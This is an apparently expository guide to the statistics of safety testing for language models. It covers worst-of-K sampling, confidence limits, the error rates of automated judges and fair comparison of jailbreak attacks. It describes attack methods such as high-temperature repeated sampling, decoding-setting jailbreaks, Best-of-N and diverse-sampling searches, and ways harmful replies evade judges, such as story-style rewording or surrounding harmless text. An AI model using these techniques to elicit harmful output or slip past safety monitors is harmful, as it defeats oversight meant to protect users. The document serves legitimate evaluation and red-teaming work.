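After 25 clean samples, p could still be as high as 11.3% at 95% confidence. The limit is 26% after 10 samples, 3.0% after 100 and 1.0% after 300. The rule of three approximates the limit after n clean samples as 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. It gives 12% for 25 samples, which is slightly too high, and becomes more accurate as n grows.

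The 95% describes the method rather than this particular prompt. A prompt with p above 11.3% would pass all 25 draws less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that p is below 11.3%, because that probability also depends on how common prompts with a higher p are.

Some tests draw far fewer than 25 samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) began with three samples per prompt at temperature 0, to mirror standard practice, and found no failure in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Three clean random draws would still allow a p as high as 63%, and three clean replies at temperature 0 are even weaker evidence about sampled use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which used the same starting protocol, makes a similar point about prompts with a perfect score, and its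 estimates kept shifting as the number of samples grew.

When many prompts produce no harmful completions, the average p has a tight upper limit, but the p of each prompt does not. If 100 prompts get 25 samples each and all 2,500 completions are harmless, the average p over those prompts is at most 0.12% at 95% confidence. But one prompt could still have a p of more than 11% if p were close to zero for the others.

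When some completions are harmful, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives both a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the p at which c or more failures in n draws would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the p at which c or fewer failures would have that probability. One failure in 25 gives an interval from 0.1% to 20.4%, and three failures give 2.5% to 31.2%. For a rate of one in a thousand measured on 10,000 draws, Angell and colleagues report an interval starting at 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. Their printed upper limit, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, is below the lower limit and must be a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³.

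Testers should say whether they used a one-sided or a two-sided limit. The 11.3% upper limit for 25 clean samples is one-sided. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error probability on each side, so its upper limit for the same data is 13.7%.

### Should the temperature match the product?

To estimate risk in use, a tester should copy the product's temperature, truncation rule, system prompt and length limit. Where a provider doesn't let users change the temperature, the default is the right setting for this purpose. The Network similarly advises that test protocols in general should reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical.

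It can make sense to sample more widely than the product does when looking for failures. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, drew 64 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 400 harmful requests, 100 from each of four benchmarks. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose steadily as they raised the temperature or the top-p threshold.

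This result and that of *The Instability of Safety*, where four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, complied least often at T = 1.0, can both hold. Its figure is an average over single replies, while Hajra and colleagues counted requests that failed at least once in 64 replies. A higher temperature can make a model refuse some requests it usually fulfils and fulfil some it usually refuses, so average compliance may fall while more requests fail at least once.

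Testers should report results from the two kinds of test separately. Suppose a prompt's probability of producing a harmful completion is p = 0.1% at the product's temperature of 0.7 and p = 2% at 1.3, and a tester draws 50 samples at each. The chance of at least one harmful completion is 65% across all 100 samples, almost entirely because of those drawn at 1.3, but only 5% across the 50 drawn at the product's temperature. The pooled failure rate would average 1.05%, which is about ten times the product's rate and half the rate at 1.3.

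Finding no harmful replies at high temperature doesn't prove that the product is safe either. In a later experiment by Hajra and colleagues, the attack success rate began to fall once the temperature was high enough to make replies incoherent.

### Are three or five samples enough?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. He bases this on the comparison described earlier, which measured how often the majority label from fewer than five Llama 3.1 8B replies matched the majority label from all five. His target was agreement above 97%.

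One reply is enough at temperature 0. At 0.3, one reply agrees 95.1% of the time and three agree 97.4%, so he recommends three. At 0.7 and 1.0, three replies fall short of the target, so he recommends all five. For testers who pool replies from all four temperatures, he recommends ten, which agree with the majority of 20 in 97.8% of cases.

The recommendation to sample five replies at higher temperatures has little evidence to support it. The experiment judges smaller samples by whether they match the result from all five replies, so it shows that three are too few but can't show that five are enough.

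A bigger limitation for safety work is that the majority label ignores rare failures. A prompt with p = 10% will have a harmless majority in five draws 99% of the time. Three draws contain no harmful reply 73% of the time, and this method counts the resulting "refusal" as correct. Larsen's numbers are useful for deciding how a model usually responds to a request, but a tester who wants to know whether it ever responds harmfully should use the table of K values above, which gives 29 samples for this p.

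### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

A fixed budget of B completions can cover many prompts once or a few prompts many times. With N prompts and n completions for each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\right) = \frac{n\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{B}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much p differs from prompt to prompt and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures the chance variation between draws for the same prompt. Only the first term grows with n, so one completion per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for its own measurements, on the assumption that additional prompts cost nothing.

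The difference can be large. In a population of requests with the same mix as the earlier 100-prompt example, two prompts in a hundred fail 60% of the time. With 2,500 completions, sampling 100 prompts 25 times each gives a standard error of 0.85 percentage points for the average failure rate, while sampling 2,500 different prompts once each gives 0.23.

But one completion per prompt can't show how p varies across prompts, which affects a worst-of-25 score. Measuring that score directly takes at least 25 completions per prompt. Beyond that, adding prompts usually reduces the error more than adding completions per prompt. With 20,000 completions, 800 prompts sampled 25 times each give a standard error of 0.7 points in this example, compared with 1.5 points for 100 prompts sampled 200 times each.

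All of this assumes that the tester wants to generalize to other requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its score on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. If a claim covers only the requests on the list, $V_{\text{between}}$ drops out of the error, and sampling more completions for the same prompts is useful.

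For fixed lists, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest a compromise of running every task once and repeating a random subset. They ran 880 coding tasks once and repeated 220 of them, for 1,100 outputs in total. If the two runs rarely disagree, the tester can justify a narrower confidence interval for the average. Their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. This would work for a single-sample failure rate, but not for rare failures, because two runs of a prompt that fails 1% of the time disagree only about 2% of the time.

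### How much does the wording matter?

An evaluation can also add prompts by rewording the same request. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests, as different users might phrase them, and estimated p for every version. The estimates for the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability was about 0.00001% with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording, which replaced a few words with near-synonyms.

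A tester who drew 10,000 samples with the original wording would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful response. Drawing ten samples with each of the 26 wordings, 260 in total, would raise that chance to at least 96%. A very large K on one wording can therefore be a poor use of the sampling budget.

That request is an extreme case, and Angell and colleagues reported only the worst of 25 rewordings for each example. The tiny probabilities for the original wordings are estimates that ordinary sampling can't check, but it did confirm that the wordings with the highest estimates produce harm within fewer draws.

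Wording seems to matter much less for average scores on tests of knowledge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. It still recommends using calls for more questions and prompt wordings instead of repeats, a change that roughly halved the error. The case for several wordings is stronger in refusal tests, where a small change in phrasing can raise a request's failure rate from almost zero to one in four.

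Spreading a fixed number of samples over more wordings leaves fewer to estimate p for each one. If 300 samples, 30 from each of ten wordings, are all harmless, the average p over those wordings is at most 1.0%, but the p of any single wording could be as high as 9.5%.

### What does stopping at the first failure lose?

A worst-of-K test with a yes-or-no judge can stop sampling a prompt after the first failed completion, because later completions can't change the verdict. A prompt with p = 60% then needs 1.7 completions on average instead of 25.

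Stopping early saves little when most prompts are safe, because those prompts still need all K completions. In the 100-prompt example, it reduces the total from 2,500 completions to about 2,430. It saves much more in tests of strong attacks, where many prompts fail within a few tries. Cheng and colleagues point out that a guaranteed budget must still allow for every run to reach its full length, because the tester can't know in advance which runs will stop early.

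A tester who stops at the first failure loses most of the information about p. Dividing one failure by the number of draws it took gives 26% on average for a prompt whose p is 10%, because early failures count for too much. The only unbiased estimate is the verdict on the first draw. Stopping at the third failure avoids this. If the third failure comes at draw t, 2/(t − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. If the tester reaches the limit of n draws with fewer than three failures, the usual c/n is the right estimate.

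Stopping early can also miss the worst failures, since a partly harmful answer on draw 3 would end the run before a fully harmful one on draw 9. The verdict on a prompt also depends on a single completion, so one false positive from the judge is enough to count the prompt as a failure.

The tester should fix the rule, whatever it is, before seeing any results. A tester who keeps sampling when a result looks too good and stops when it looks right will get a biased answer even if every sample is drawn fairly.

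### Can a tester choose more varied samples?

Most independent samples for a harmful request are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues try to avoid using compute on these with a method called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling. To produce 64 replies, it starts 1,024 and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 that are fairly probable under the model and differ most in meaning, extends them by another 64 tokens, and keeps 64 of those to finish. The selection doesn't use a judge. The method measures differences in meaning from the model's internal states, so in this form it needs access to the model's weights.

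On average across four open models and four sets of 100 requests, the 64 selected replies included a harmful one for 96% of requests, against 70% for 64 independent replies. With 16 replies, the figures were 83% and 45%. For every model and set of requests, the 64 selected replies reached at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 independent ones.

According to the abstract, the method matches large-scale independent sampling with 8% to 29% of the compute. The paper's measurements support that range only for the time the method takes to produce 64 replies, relative to the time for 1,024 independent replies, on two models. On Qwen3-14B, the relative time fell from 29% for replies of 512 tokens to 8% for replies of 4,096. On Llama-2-13B, it was between 10% and 17%. If these timings are for full-length replies, the saving in a real test could be smaller, because independent refusals stop early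 and take little time.

The method takes more computation than drawing the same number of independent replies. Producing 64 selected replies of 512 tokens means generating as many tokens as 208 independent replies would need, and producing 16 means generating as many as 184 would need. The comparison of 83% with 45% is therefore fair if the main constraint is how many replies people can read, but not if it is how much text can be generated.

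The success rates look high. Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful reply for 98–100% of requests within 1,024 independent draws, whereas Angell and colleagues found a rate of 63.9% for the same model after 10,000 draws. The requests and the judges differed, and either difference could explain the gap.

A search like this no longer estimates p. Suppose p is 1%, so that about ten of the 1,024 replies are heading towards harm. The method discards most of the refusals because they resemble each other, and might keep eight of the ten. The final set would then be 12.5% harmful, but that figure doesn't measure how often a user would see harm. The rule of three doesn't apply if the final set contains no harmful replies either, because the method may have discarded them.

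It also can do little to find failures far rarer than one in 1,024, because it mostly chooses among openings that the model has already produced. On Qwen3-32B, 1,024 independent replies exposed harm for only 56% of one set of requests, and the method exposed it for 43% with 64 replies.

The method is better suited to finding harmful replies for safety training. When Hajra and colleagues trained a model against the replies the method found, the success rate of 64 independent samples fell from 75% to 24%. Training against harmful replies from independent sampling reduced it only to 36%.

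### A worked test plan

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant at T = 0.7 and wants to know how it handles requests for help with phishing. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Goal | Catch any listed wording that fails at least 1% of the time, with a 95% chance for each, and estimate the single-sample and worst-of-25 rates |
| Prompts | 40 requests in five ordinary wordings each, 200 prompts in all |
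| Samples and K | 300 completions per prompt, with scores for K = 1, 25 and 100 |
| Settings | The product's model version, temperature, truncation, system prompt and length limit, with a new conversation for every draw |
| Stopping rule | All 300 draws for every prompt, whatever the early results |
| Separate search | 6,000 completions at a higher temperature, using further wordings |
| Cost | 66,000 completions, or $132 at an assumed $0.002 each for generation and automatic judging |

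If a prompt produces no harmful completions in 300 samples, the upper limit on p, its probability of producing one, is 1.0%. If all five wordings of a request produce none in 300 samples each, the upper limit on their average p is 0.2%.

The plan gives much weaker support for claims about phishing requests in general, because it includes only 40 of them. If about half fail within 25 draws, the standard error for the wider population could be as much as 8 points. The company should calculate that error by treating the 40 requests as the independent units, since the five wordings of each request are related. If the average rate mattered more to the company than catching 1% failures, it would be better to test more requests with fewer samples each.

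Any wording that fails in the separate search gets 300 new draws at the product's settings, at extra cost. The company reports those results separately and leaves them out of the averages, because it picked those wordings for having failed.

Conventions for publishing such tests are still forming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For this plan, the company should publish the settings, the dates, the judge and its threshold for harm, the stopping rule and the method used to calculate each interval. It should also record any change to the protocol, with the reason and the effect on the results, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. The number of harmful completions for each prompt would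 be the most useful thing to publish, because anyone could use it to calculate the score for any K up to 300.

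## What can make a worst-of-K result misleading?

A worst-of-K test fails a prompt if the judge marks any of its K completions as harmful. Judges sometimes mark harmless completions as harmful, and every extra completion is another chance for that mistake. Suppose a judge makes it on a share f of harmless completions, the false-alarm rate, and that its mistakes are independent. A prompt that never produces harm then fails the test with probability

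$$1-(1-f)^K$$

| False-alarm rate f | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A worst-of-K test fails a prompt if the judge flags any of its K completions, so a judge that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless completions fails 39% of prompts at K = 100 even when all their completions are harmless. Keeping that figure to 1% requires a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless completions without a false alarm to show that a judge is this accurate.

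*Position* recommends checking about 100 verdicts by hand for every new attack or defence, which can expose a badly biased judge. But a judge that correctly clears 100 harmless completions could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, and at K = 100 it would then fail 95% of safe prompts.

False alarms distort a worst-of-K score much more than a single-sample rate. In the earlier 100-prompt example, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% raises the single-sample rate from 1.3% to 1.8% and worst-of-25 from 4.0% to 15.3%. Worst-of-25 rises more because the false alarms are spread over all 100 prompts, while most of the harmful completions come from just two. As a result, 74% of the prompts that fail have no harmful completion, even though false alarms make up only 28% of the completions that the judge marks as harmful.

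### What if the judge keeps making the same mistake?

The 39% figure assumes that the judge is equally likely to wrongly flag any harmless reply. Real judges make more mistakes on some kinds of reply than on others. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in ten replies to 5% of safe prompts and none of the replies to the rest. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.5%, but only 5% of safe prompts fail at K = 100. If the judge instead flags every reply to 0.5% of safe prompts and no others, 0.5% of safe prompts fail at any K.

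At the same average error rate, judge errors distort a worst-of-K score less when they cluster on a few prompts than when they are spread across many. But clustered errors are harder to remove, because drawing more completions or rerunning the judge repeats them.

Published error rates for judges are consistent with observed worst-of-K results only if the errors cluster rather than occur independently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to most of three human annotators. The false-alarm rates ranged from 10% to 22%. If errors were independent, even a 10% rate would make practically every prompt fail at K = 100 when all its completions were safe. Yet Olmo-3-7B, tested with a different judge, failed on only 17.9% of requests after 10,000 completions each. Most completions in such a test are plain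 refusals, which a judge can recognize easily.

A judge that samples its verdicts adds errors that are closer to independent across verdicts. It may label the same refusal correctly 99 times and wrongly once, and a worst-of-100 test then reports the wrong label as its result. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, so it suits the judge even when the model under test should sample.

### How reliable are judges on attacked models?

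*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) evaluated judges on the kind of reply that a worst-of-K test selects. The experimenters attacked four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench, using five methods, one of which repeated the plain request. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5.

People considered 1,437 of these flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, according to the paper's counts. The percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round, giving 78% as harmful. The paper reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four out of five flags were false alarms.

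Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. Changing the threshold for harm didn't help much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

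People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample left out the ordinary refusals that are easy to judge. The comparison with a coin flip therefore doesn't apply to judges in general, and the sample can't give a false-alarm rate for all replies. But the comparison is relevant to worst-of-K tests, because a prompt's verdict depends on the flagged replies.

Some of the successes that Beyer and colleagues found within 50 replies may also be false alarms. They used StrongREJECT with the same threshold as this audit, which also included two of their models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the error is uncertain because they used a different selection of HarmBench requests and far fewer tries than the 10,000 that one attack in the audit allowed.

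The Best-of-N attack makes small random changes to a request and samples a reply to each version. In one comparison, each method's success rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the methods before this correction and the lowest afterwards.

Multiplying a worst-of-K score by precision corrects it only roughly. In the 100-prompt example, it would reduce 15.3% to 11.0%, still far above the true 4.0%. It can also correct too much when a request has several flagged replies, because only one of them has to be harmful. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but 13 independent ones would include at least one harmful reply 96% of the time.

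*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. But if all the flagged replies to a request share the same misleading feature, 13 of them may be no better evidence than one.

### Missed harm

Judges also mark harmful completions as harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, combine the two errors in a formula for the measured rate. Applied to a single prompt, it gives the chance that the judge marks a completion as harmful:

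$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Here s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful completions it flags. If errors are independent, the measured worst-of-K score for the prompt is 1 − (1 − m)^K.

When a judge misses harmful completions, the worst-of-K result changes little for prompts that fail often but much more for prompts that fail rarely. If p is 60% and the judge misses half of the harmful completions, a worst-of-25 test still records a failure more than 99.9% of the time. With p = 1% and K = 100, the same judge reduces the chance of a recorded failure from 63% to 39%. A prompt with no harmful completions also has a 39% chance of a recorded failure if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so the score alone can't distinguish these two cases.

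More samples can make up for random misses, but not for a kind of harm that the judge always misses. Eiras and colleagues tested four judges, which missed between 2% and 50% of harmful replies. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. When the replies read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. A model that tends to answer in stories would look safer with this judge, however many completions the tester drew.

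Deliberate changes to the replies can mislead a judge even more. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, missed every harmful reply after the experimenters added harmless text around each one. Eiras and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate can give a false sense of security.

A worst-of-K result can also mislead when some of the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many began with "Can you", so a model could answer just by saying that it was able to help. Such requests can inflate a score even at K = 1, and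 even when the judge identifies compliance correctly.

### Checking the flagged completions by hand

Human review is the most direct remedy for false alarms, and a worst-of-K test requires reviewing far fewer completions than it draws. In the 100-prompt example with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the judge flags about 45 of 2,500 completions. In the phishing test plan, which draws 60,000 completions at the product's settings, the same rate would produce about 300 false alarms.

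A reviewer should start with the highest-scoring completion for each failed prompt. If that completion is harmless, the reviewer has to read the other flagged completions too, because a lower-scoring one may be harmful.

Reviewing flagged completions can't reveal harm that the judge missed. To estimate how much it missed, people also need to label a random sample of unflagged completions, and that sample must be large if failures are rare. If one unflagged completion in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 will contain no harmful completions about 74% of the time.

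Human labels can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them on whether a reply was harmful. The researchers had asked the annotators to label compliance rather than usefulness, so attack code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. A tester interested in usable instructions would need a stricter standard.

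Human review can change the result of a comparison. *Position* re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. With automated judging, o1 replied safely to about 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). With human judging, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge made more mistakes on Claude's replies than on o1's.

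### Does a second judge help?

Suppose two judges each have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At K = 100, using one judge alone would fail 39% of safe prompts. Counting a completion as harmful only if both judges flag it reduces this to 0.25% if their errors are independent, but only to 9.5% if the second judge repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms.

The audit of attacked models found that judges share mistakes. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. One judge was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of the replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy on those replies would have stayed near 54%. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear match with human ratings.

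Requiring judges to agree also misses more harm. Eiras and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier flagged 88% of harmful completions and ShieldGemma flagged 50%. If the two judges' errors are independent, both will flag only 44%. It is safer to have people review every completion that either judge flags, starting with the disagreements.

Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. *Position* compares HarmBench's classifier with StrongREJECT on 5.27 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, but the gap varied, reaching 24 points by model and 25 by attack. At least one judge must therefore be treating some models or attacks differently from others.

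### Can a tester correct the score with measured error rates?

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can correct the average rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation for the measured rate. In the notation used here,

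$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{m}-\hat{f}}{\hat{s}-\hat{f}}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the share of completions that the judge flags, and people label a calibration set of completions to estimate s and f.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of all completions, 90% of harmful ones and 2% of harmless ones. The corrected failure rate is (3% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or 1.1%. But if the 2% comes from six false alarms on 300 harmless completions, its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 2.6%, even if the other two figures are exact. When harm is rare, the overall flag rate and the false-alarm rate are both small and nearly equal, so a small error in either has a large effect on the corrected rate.

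The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless completions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors in the calibration figures grow in proportion to 1/J.

This makes it very hard to correct a worst-of-K score directly. If the verdict on a whole prompt is the test result, each extra completion lowers J by giving safe prompts another chance to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a judge catches every failing prompt and has an independent false alarm rate of 0.5% per completion. J is then 0.88 at K = 25 and 0.61 at K = 100. At K = 1,000 it is below 0.01, and the correction would multiply errors by about 150.

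Correcting p for each prompt before calculating the worst-of-K score avoids that problem, but it requires many completions per prompt and works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt. For most tests, reviewing the flagged completions is more reliable.

A tester comparing two models might save money by measuring the judge's errors on only one and using them to correct the results for both. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, this made the comparison more biased than no correction. In a test on biology questions, it reversed the sign of a real difference between the models and gave a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

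Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model. PPI++, which was more stable in his simulations, takes the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's failure rates on the full set and on that sample. It also needs human labels for each model. The same algebra applies to safety tests, but the size of these errors there is unknown because his real-data evidence comes from a knowledge benchmark.

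### Success rates that estimate different quantities

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of a quantity whose definition includes what counts as harm, which requests the test represents, what the attacker can do and how the tester combines several attempts. Two rates can show which model is safer only if these quantities are comparable and the test measures them accurately.

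A success rate from one attempt can't be fairly compared with a rate from the best of 392. Researchers have likened this comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The new treatment might look better only because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would narrow both confidence intervals but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

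Despite its name, an "attack success rate" is usually a share of requests rather than attacks, and the definition of a successful request varies. Suppose one wording works on four requests out of ten and a second wording works on four others. The best single wording has a success rate of 40%, but at least one wording works on 80% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that use the label "Top-1" for both quantities.

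Choosing the best setting and scoring it on the same requests also biases the score upward. If 49 settings all had a true success rate of 20%, and each was measured with an independent standard error of four points, the highest result would be about 29% on average. The tester has to measure the chosen setting again on new requests to get a fair figure.

### Did changing the decoding settings make models less safe?

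In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tried to make models comply by changing only how the models generated text. They sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, or 392 replies per request. They scored the replies with one classifier, then used a second to determine whether the highest-scoring reply was harmful.

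They reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for text to add to a request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that the GCG result came from one reply per request, generated after 500 search steps. If a model fails on a request 1% of the time, 392 independent tries would produce at least one failure 98% of the time. A failure probability of 0.56% on every request would be enough to produce a success rate of 89%. They suggest a more comparable figure for GCG would count a request as successful if any of 392 prompts from its search worked.

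Matching the number of replies would still leave the methods using different amounts of computation. According to Beyer and colleagues, generating GCG's one reply takes less than 0.01% of its total computation at default settings. At that rate, 392 replies would take less than 4% of the computation of a GCG search. The original comparison put GCG at a disadvantage by allowing it fewer attempts, but probably gave it an unfair advantage in computation. It doesn't show which method is more effective, though repeated sampling may well have needed less computation to succeed.

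Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and classifiers, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

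The average stayed flat as the temperature rose because many requests that had usually succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the rest never do. At a higher temperature, those 20 succeed 80% of the time, 40 others succeed 10% of the time and 40 still never do. The average success rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries rises from 20% to about 60%.

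Huang, Gupta and colleagues had reported that certain decoding settings make models more vulnerable, which Chouldechova and colleagues read as a claim about single replies. The 13B result contradicts part of that claim, because most settings barely changed the single-reply risk. But the single-reply rate for Llama 2 7B Chat did rise noticeably with temperature.

Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to varied sampling combined with repetition, rather than to the decoding settings themselves. This is right for the 13B model's single-reply rate, but settings still matter to an attacker who can try many times. Repetition adds little near greedy decoding and a great deal at high temperature, so the increase can't be split into one part due to settings and another due to repetition.

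The original experiment used one classifier to pick a reply and another to judge it, so the judge had one chance per request to raise a false alarm instead of 392. When Chouldechova and colleagues had the judge pick the reply as well, success rates rose only modestly. This could mean that false alarms were rare, or that the two classifiers made the same mistakes, since they had the same kind of training on similar data.

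### Do complicated attacks beat asking again?

To show that an attack with many attempts helps, it should succeed more often than the plain request repeated the same number of times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, each with about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was a single reply to the plain request. The baseline success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at T = 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in the original study had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent benefit of those attacks could come from repetition.

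The 83% probably overstates the harm. Some of the 160 requests are ones that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize as harmless or borderline. Replies at T = 2.0 can also be incoherent, and judges tend to make mistakes on unusual text. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had to filter out replies that contained only an end-of-text marker because their judge flagged them as harmful. An automated judge that scores 50 replies per request has many chances to be wrong. The argument for a repeated baseline still holds, because the same errors would also inflate the attacks' measured success rates.

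### Why can rankings change as K grows?

As K grows, a worst-of-K score depends less on the average failure probability and more on how many prompts have a failure probability above roughly 1/K. Suppose model A fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 2% of the time on every prompt. Model A has the higher average failure rate, but model B gets the worse score when K is large.

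| K | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

Model B looks safer up to K = 5 and less safe from K = 6 onward. The ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini also reversed as K increased, and the ranking of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B may have too. The rankings at K = 1 and K = 100 can differ and both be correct, because the first shows which model more often gives a harmful response when a user asks once, and the second shows which more often gives at least one when a user asks 100 times.

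Judge errors can create the same pattern. If model B never produced a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its replies, its scores would match those in the table. Reading a few of the flagged replies would reveal the mistake, but more sampling would not.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Which budget to hold equal when comparing attacks depends on what limits the attacker. If a provider blocks accounts after too many suspicious requests, the attacks should have the same K. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, equal computation is more realistic. Beyer and colleagues estimate two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token processed, and four more where an attack must calculate gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 100-token prompt with a 500-token reply takes about 10 trillion operations.

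*Position* also allows comparing the budgets that attacks need to reach a fixed success rate. It recommends reporting single-attempt attacks separately from many-attempt attacks, partly because a provider can more easily notice a stream of similar requests than a single one.

The requests and settings should match too, including details that papers often omit. *Position* ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and filtering. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt reduced it to 47%. A ten-point difference between two papers could therefore come entirely from such details.

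Requests also need to match when a tester compares kinds of harm. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult requests tested were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningful if both sets of requests represent the harmful requests that real users make.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each produce harm half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge recognizes 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 90% of the second's, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%. Equal accuracy can hide this difference, so testers should report the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each model.

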